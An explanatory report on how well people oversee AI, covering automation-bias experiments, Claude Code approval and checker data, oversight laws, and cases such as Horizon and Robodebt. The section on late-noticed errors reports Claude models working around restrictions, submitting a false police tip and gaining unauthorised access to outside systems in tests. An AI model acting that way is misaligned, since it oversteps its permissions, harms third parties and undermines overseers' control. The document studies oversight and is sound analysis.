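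The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, notes that readers' accuracy also fell when an AI missed a cancer, an error of omission. In another trial, wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

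These experiments show how doctors react to errors, but researchers plant far more errors than a good system makes. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 people to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. A system can therefore benefit patients overall even if their doctors would often accept its wrong advice.

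### Skills that go unused

A reviewer who stops practising may eventually be unable to check a machine's work even when they try. The most-cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can highlight possible growths on screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopy. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though exposure to AI may not have caused the whole decline.

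But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else could have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or how busy the doctors were. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, not a demonstrated effect.

A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

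| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither Norwegian group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The odds of finding a growth fell by about 27% in the Polish study, but the Norwegian estimates make a fall of more than about 24% unlikely in either group.

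Both studies could be right, for several reasons. The Norwegian team did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and an earlier trial found that AI mostly helped doctors find small growths, so a loss of skill at spotting the smallest ones would not show up. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

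Pilots have long worked with automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots' instrument-scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

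Nobody tested these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. But the pattern matters for oversight, because a supervisor mostly needs the mental skills, such as knowing what should be happening and noticing when it isn't.

### Who takes the blame

People may also check less if they expect a machine to take some of the blame. Irlenbusch describes experiments with real donations at stake in which people delegated moral choices more often to an AI than to another person. In another experiment, people who had delegated a task were treated more leniently after a bad result if a machine had failed than if another person had.

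These experiments measured whether people delegate decisions, not how carefully they review them afterwards. Responsibility can also make people more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors of commission. Irlenbusch reports that experienced workers can be more averse to algorithms because they feel more accountable for the consequences of bad advice.

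Whether people check automated advice probably depends on which mistake brings more blame. Doctors have a reason to defer to a machine if they would face awkward questions for overruling it when it was right, but they have a reason to look for its errors if they are held responsible for them.

### Good advice that people reject

People also ignore correct automated advice. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, doctors scored 76% on written cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the doctors would have scored much higher if they had adopted its answers.

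Irlenbusch gives similar examples from organisations. In a field experiment on hiring teachers in Ghana, a fully automated process did better than people assisted by AI, because the human evaluators ignored the recommendations and returned to their own ways of grading. In other studies, managers overrode algorithms because of their prior beliefs or conflicts of interest, which made the predictions less useful.

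The same person can reject good advice on one question and accept bad advice on another. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were harder to persuade when they had been more confident in their first answer. Misplaced confidence makes people stubborn, but confidence can also help them notice mistakes in the advice. In one experiment without feedback, when a chatbot disagreed with an answer participants had been confident about, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. When they had been unsure, they were no more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones.

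Knowledge of the subject seems to help people tell which advice to reject. Irlenbusch likewise reports that people reviewing loans improved on an algorithm by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case.

### Whether distrust makes people check

People who think well of AI seem to catch fewer of its errors. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI and automation a week before the checking task. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

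The sceptics were more accurate partly because of how the test was designed. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured people who doubted them. In ordinary use, where most suggestions are right, the correct suggestions that sceptics reject could easily outweigh the extra errors they catch.

Shaw and Nave also found that people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But they measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on ChatGPT may have led people to report more trust. Neither study randomly assigned attitudes, so neither shows whether making people more distrustful would make them check more carefully.

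Doubting a particular adviser doesn't always stop people from following its advice either. When Jones and colleagues withheld feedback, participants rated an always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than an always-right one. On the final question, they still adopted the always-wrong chatbot's answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the always-right one.

Distrust may protect people from an AI tool's errors mainly by keeping them from using it, which also deprives them of its help. In the second of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted ChatGPT at most once trusted AI less than more frequent users did. When there was no time limit, they solved about half of the puzzles whether or not ChatGPT had the right answer, while more frequent users solved 80% when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

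People lose that kind of protection when they can't choose whether to see the advice. In the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as summaries now do in many search engines. With no money at stake, people without AI answered "I don't know" 35% of the time, compared with 1% for those who saw the AI's answers.

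## How people supervise AI agents as they gain experience

Automated advice has no effect until a person acts on it. An AI agent can run programs, edit files, send messages or fill in forms itself, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them.

People can supervise an agent at several points. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to update the prices on a website. The owner can approve each change before the agent makes it, or watch the agent work and interrupt if something looks wrong. The agent may also stop to ask about an unclear instruction. The owner can also check the site after the agent finishes, but by then a customer may have paid the wrong price. Only the first method requires a person to approve every action beforehand, and it is also the most tedious.

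### Approving less and interrupting more

The most detailed data on how supervision changes with experience come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study looked closely at Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

People who had used an AI agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

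One reading is that oversight weakens with experience. People stop checking individual actions because the agent usually gets them right (automation complacency), and they interrupt more often because they are impatient or have changed their plans. Anthropic favours another reading, in which people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

The reasons people interrupt give each reading some support. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group (32%), people supplied missing technical context or corrections, as an attentive supervisor would. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help (7%) or wanted something different (5%). These shares cover all users, so they don't show why experienced users interrupt more.

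Counting only interruptions also understates how often new users step in, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request. Suppose a new user answers three requests per turn and refuses 3% of them, the average rate Anthropic later reported. That user would refuse at least one request in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³). If they also interrupted 5% of turns, they would step in during about 13% of turns, more often than an experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns.

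Experienced users may also differ from new ones in ways unrelated to experience. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. That group excludes people who tried the agent, distrusted it and left. Those who stayed may have taken on harder tasks, which need more human input, and had more time to find the setting that turns off the requests.

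Researchers would need to know which errors people miss to tell the two readings apart. If people only supervise in a different way as they gain experience, they should catch as many harmful actions in their 500th session as in their tenth, on equally difficult work, and early enough to prevent damage. If their oversight weakens, they should miss more or notice later. Researchers could test this by planting harmless errors in the same people's sessions at both stages.

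Data on outcomes would help too. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study from outside Anthropic, combines Claude Code usage records with productivity data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. But productivity is a poor measure of oversight, because a team that overlooks errors may finish sooner.

Stepping in less can also be the right response to a better agent. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with an error that both Claude and the staff missed could have been counted as a success.

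### What people do with permission requests

The evidence on step-by-step approval is more discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber discussed an earlier figure of 93%.

These rates alone don't prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably safe. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single technical command, although some of those rejections must be changes of mind rather than corrections.

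Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated checker, which reviews each action the agent proposes, blocked 89% of the same commands.

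| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the checker alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands the checker missed.

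The testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with oversight weakening, although the decline occurred within a session rather than over months of use.

People might be more careful with their own work than the testers were in a practice environment, where a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. The share of dangerous commands blocked also doesn't account for false alarms, since a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because business customers who use the automated checker complete about 25% more code changes.

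Data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which method to use and may have kept manual approval for riskier tasks.

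Many users had already stopped reviewing requests. By summer 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For these users, the automated checker may add oversight rather than replace their own review.

In August, Anthropic made the checker the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

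The new default will make future usage data harder to interpret. Switching on automatic approval used to be some evidence of trust, but a beginner who now starts with automated checks may never have opened the settings.

### How much AI-written code people review

Programmers now supervise AI on a large scale. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers review it. The share may be lower at other companies. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

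Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that humans remain involved.

A person's involvement doesn't guarantee careful checking. An engineer can approve a change after reading every line or after a quick glance.

Careful review may matter more when an agent writes the code than when a programmer does, because the reviewer may be the first person to think about how the code works.

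There is little evidence on how developers make these decisions. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. Experienced developers may give clearer instructions and so get better code, or they may check the code less. The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic examined the actions of agents that its customers had built with Claude, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classification sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks involve more steps, so approving every step takes longer, and they may also attract experienced users who prefer to let the agent run.

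Agents can make up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification, but only if they stop at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

### Errors that people noticed late

Agents sometimes carry on when they should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

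On July 18, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The police learned of it 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

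Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

These incidents show a weakness in the idea that people can intervene when necessary instead of approving each step. Someone has to notice a problem in time to prevent it, and in an automated test there may be nobody watching. The incidents happened during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, so they don't show how well customers supervise agents.

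Reviewing records afterwards can be slow and still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 test-run records. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only after Anthropic found more records in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

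Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude judged only the same four incidents to be serious. At one minute per record, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review those 9.2 million. People can't review most of what agents do at this scale, so they have to rely on other AI systems to decide what needs human attention.

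Discovering a mistake late matters most when nobody can undo the action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In its sample of nearly a million actions, that is about 8,000.

### From programmers to the public

Most of this evidence comes from people who write software. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's customer data, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Claude Code users are also unusually practised. They spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions.

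Programmers can run code to test whether it works before releasing it, but checking a legal argument or a diagnosis often takes as much expertise as producing it. So even if programmers successfully move from approving an agent's steps to watching for trouble, lawyers and doctors may find the same move harder.

Members of the public would probably do no better than the professional testers at spotting a dangerous technical command. They may do better when an agent's actions are described in plain language and concern something they know well. For example, a person can easily see that an agent is about to book a table for the wrong evening.

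Many new users may never go through a stage of approving every step, because automated checks are becoming the default in ordinary apps. How much they supervise will then depend less on trust built through experience than on what the app shows them and whether they can understand it. A user can check an agent's restaurant booking by reading the confirmation, but may not discover a mistake in a tax return it filed until the tax office writes to them.

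## Laws that depend on a human being able to say no

Many laws let a machine make or shape a decision as long as a person can review or reverse it. This way, legislators don't have to ban a system that may be useful or decide how accurate it has to be. They leave that judgment to a reviewer, case by case.

Some laws require a person to review a decision before it takes effect. For example, a bank employee may have to approve each decision to refuse a loan. Other laws let a rejected applicant ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. Either way, the applicant is protected only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong decision and is free to change it.

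### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out requirements for human oversight in unusual detail. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score people for credit or help decide who gets public benefits. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to reject or reverse any output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar.

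Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act mentions no other cognitive bias and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects causes of the bias that lie in a system's design and the setting in which people use it. For instance, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how long a reviewer has for each case.

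Another article, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets the share of errors that overseers should catch. A regulator can check that a reviewer attended a course on automation bias, but it is much harder to check that the reviewer stays aware of the bias when busy. Awareness may not be enough either, since wrong advice in an earlier trial misled even physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

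The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would spot 70% of false matches, and their errors were independent, together they would spot 91%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a resemblance that fools one person is likely to fool another. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

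None of these duties applies yet. Stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They must now comply from December 2, 2027. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry trade body, gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into other products.

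### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions where a law authorises the decision, where the decision is necessary for a contract or where the person has explicitly consented. In the last two cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

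Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee sign off whatever the machine recommends. European data protection regulators have said in guidance that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But the EU's highest court did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023, in a case about credit scores (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023).

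According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to erase some of her data and tell her more about what it held. If only the bank had made a decision, there would have been a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would have owed her nothing under Article 22 and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

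In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, a phrase quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The credit agency, and not just the lender, must then comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

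The ruling's test is how the lender uses the score, not whether a human was present, so it is harder to evade than a rule that only requires a signature. But the ruling doesn't define "strongly". A bank that nearly always follows the score may still be checking carefully, so a court would have to look at how its staff handled individual files.

### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they rested on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies can then do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer when something goes wrong.

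Working conditions make matters worse. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

Experiments published since have mostly supported Green on biased systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, and found them as likely to follow recommendations from an AI system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with and without help from simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI without racial preferences. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

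Discrimination is especially hard for a reviewer to catch. If two candidates are equally qualified, choosing either one looks reasonable, and the bias shows only when someone counts the choices across hundreds of vacancies. A law that lets reviewers reverse decisions one at a time won't reveal the pattern.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made their risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers had an advantage over most experimental subjects because they had heard the caller's account and could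 look up the family's records.

Review after a complaint may also work better than routine review, because complaints help reviewers find errors. Suppose a system wrongly refuses ten applicants out of 1,000. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 files will find an error in only one of every hundred, even if she misses none. If seven of the ten complain, along with 20 people whom the system treated correctly, the reviewer has only 27 files to read, and about a quarter of them contain an error. The applicants may also supply facts that the system never had. But the three wrongly refused applicants who did not complain get no help.

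Another reply is that a human reviewer has value even if they don't improve accuracy, because people are entitled to have someone hear them and answer for the result. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't justify relaxing the standards for the algorithm.

Green's alternative in the 2022 paper would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. This would be slower and more expensive than naming a reviewer, and the agency would have to repeat its tests whenever the system changed substantially. But such a requirement is compatible with Article 14 and would probably help it protect people better.

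### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

Courts in England and Wales failed hundreds of people who ran local post offices, even though courts are supposed to be the last place where a person can challenge a machine's output.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts have since presumed that computers worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) explains. Thimbleby suggests in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption seemed intuitive because computers are so impressive, and that it sped up cases by avoiding technical arguments.

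The presumption is modest in theory because a defendant can defeat it with evidence of a fault, but has to find that evidence, which usually belongs to the other side.

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, across its branches from 1999. Horizon sometimes showed false shortfalls. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches liable for them and prosecuted many. More than 900 were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. In the previous 11 years there were 90 such convictions, most of them after the Post Office began using Horizon in 1996. This roughly sevenfold rise in the yearly rate might have led someone to question whether subpostmasters had become so much more dishonest.

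Subpostmasters did object at the time. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer and had no access to the technical records that might have revealed a fault. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon was working properly in all material respects. Castleton owed about £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt.

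Seema Misra's lawyers and expert witness repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon's faults and argued that the trial would be unfair without it. The trial went ahead, the jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting, often in the hope of avoiding prison, so no court tested the evidence against them.

For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu staff could. The turning point came when 555 claimants pooled their resources for a civil case and obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a special Act in 2024.

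The presumption was not the only cause. The Post Office also withheld evidence and acted as both alleged victim and prosecutor. Judges and juries can also defer to a computer when no rule requires it. Mayer Brown notes that Parliament never introduced an equivalent presumption for civil cases, yet Castleton lost in a civil court.

The presumption can also lead courts to misjudge probability. Suppose that in one year, ten out of 10,000 branches lose money to theft, and software faults create false shortfalls at another ten. The software can reasonably be called reliable, since it has worked properly at 99.9% of branches, but half of the shortfalls are false. If the Post Office prosecuted all 20 subpostmasters, a court that relied on the software's general record would convict ten innocent people.

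Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, acknowledging in its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that it had proved flawed. Simply restoring section 69 would be difficult, because almost every case now involves digital material and the old rule could cover every text message. The ministry therefore proposed to limit any change to software-generated evidence, including evidence from AI and algorithms. It also worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

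The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when Lord Beamish called it an absurdity in the House of Lords, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. He asked the government to commit to following the matter up through the criminal and civil procedure rules. New rules could, for example, make prosecutors disclose known faults in their software, even if the presumption survived. The presumption still appears to be the law in December 2026.

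### Where a person could have stopped Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a government can remove the human check from a process. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme automatically matched tax and benefit records to claim money back from people who had received benefits.

People's benefit payments depended on their income in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only a yearly total, which the scheme divided evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count this person as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had truthfully reported earning nothing.

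Several people were in a position to stop this, as the table shows.

| Step | Who could have objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Design, 2014 | Government lawyers | They advised that averaging might be unlawful, but the scheme went ahead |
| The system finds a mismatch | A compliance officer | The scheme dropped the usual check of pay records with employers |
| The government sends a letter | The person who received benefits | They had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to disprove the debt |
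| Appeal, 2017 | A tribunal member | Terry Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the scheme continued |

The second step was the best place for routine human review. An officer who telephoned the employer would have learned at once that the person had stopped working there. Calling took time but no technical skill, and saving staff time was one of the scheme's main attractions.

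Without that check, people had to prove they did not owe the money, and some simply paid. Subpostmasters similarly had to prove that Horizon was wrong.

Carney's ruling shows the difference between overriding an output and stopping a system. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind, so the ruling cancelled one person's debt and set no precedent. The government did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019. In all, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A right to human review would have prevented this only if the law had also required the government to re-examine every similar debt once a reviewer found that the method was wrong.

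### Political promises of human control

Political leaders have recently promised human control of AI in much broader terms. On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept. The first is that AI "does what we want" and that people can notice a malfunction and intervene. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

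The statement doesn't define control. It could mean approving each important action, reversing actions afterwards, or being able to switch a system off. An operator may have one kind of control without another, such as being able to shut down an agent but not recall the emails it has sent. The statement also doesn't define who "we" are when a company, its customers and a government want different things from the same system. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, and these may clarify some of this.

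Burnham's first guardrail also depends on a technical ability that may not exist. The institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Green made a similar complaint, on a smaller scale, about the 41 policies.

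The United States and China have given different accounts of what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that they must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". The second version would leave smaller operations to machines, and Bessent did not say what makes an operation major.

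Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It mentions no reply from Trump on AI and no agreement about military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

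In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower and clearer commitment, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither country explained how the other could verify it. The 2026 agreement, as Bessent describes it, covers far more decisions, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. On Bessent's wording, an officer who took ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine would count as involved.

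## Public distrust as a brake on AI and as a safety margin

Laws on human oversight mostly take effect once an organisation has decided to use an AI system. Public distrust can act earlier, by making people and organisations adopt AI more slowly or not at all. This delays any benefits of the technology, but it may also provide a safety margin, a gap between what AI systems could be given to decide and what people let them decide.

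### Who can slow AI down

Customers can choose not to use AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, and that 60% of these non-users said they weren't interested. People can be uninterested in chatbots without distrusting them, so these figures don't show how many non-users avoid them because of distrust.

Workers can ignore a tool their employer provides, as the evaluators in Ghana did with recommendations on hiring teachers. They can also refuse together, as dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts did in February 2025 when they ratified a six-year contract that rules out fully automated port terminals. Professions can ask legislators for protection. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with the support of the state's association of social workers. Dockworkers and social workers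 had jobs to protect, so distrust of machine judgment was not their only reason to resist.

The most visible resistance has come from local governments, which have blocked the data centres that AI runs on. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported in June that US communities had passed more than 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023, most of them in 2026. By October the number was nearly 500 (Scripps News, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 bans, pauses or resolutions between June and October (Ortiz, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, 2026).

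State politicians have been more hesitant than local ones to restrict data centres. In June, *As data center worries grow* (Collins, 2026) reported that state bills to do so were struggling to pass, while towns and councils were having more success. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but governors and state legislators were wary of following New York's lead.

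These bans are weak evidence of distrust of AI itself. Residents can object to a data centre's noise or its use of power and water and still use chatbots every day. Chang reports that communities paused projects partly to negotiate benefits, which suggests that some would accept a data centre on better terms.

### What voters want

Polls consistently find that Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Stanford HAI reports a survey in which 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. The first group was larger in all 50 states.

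Support for stopping the most advanced AI depends on how pollsters ask about it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, published a poll in which 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. In September 2026, the CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

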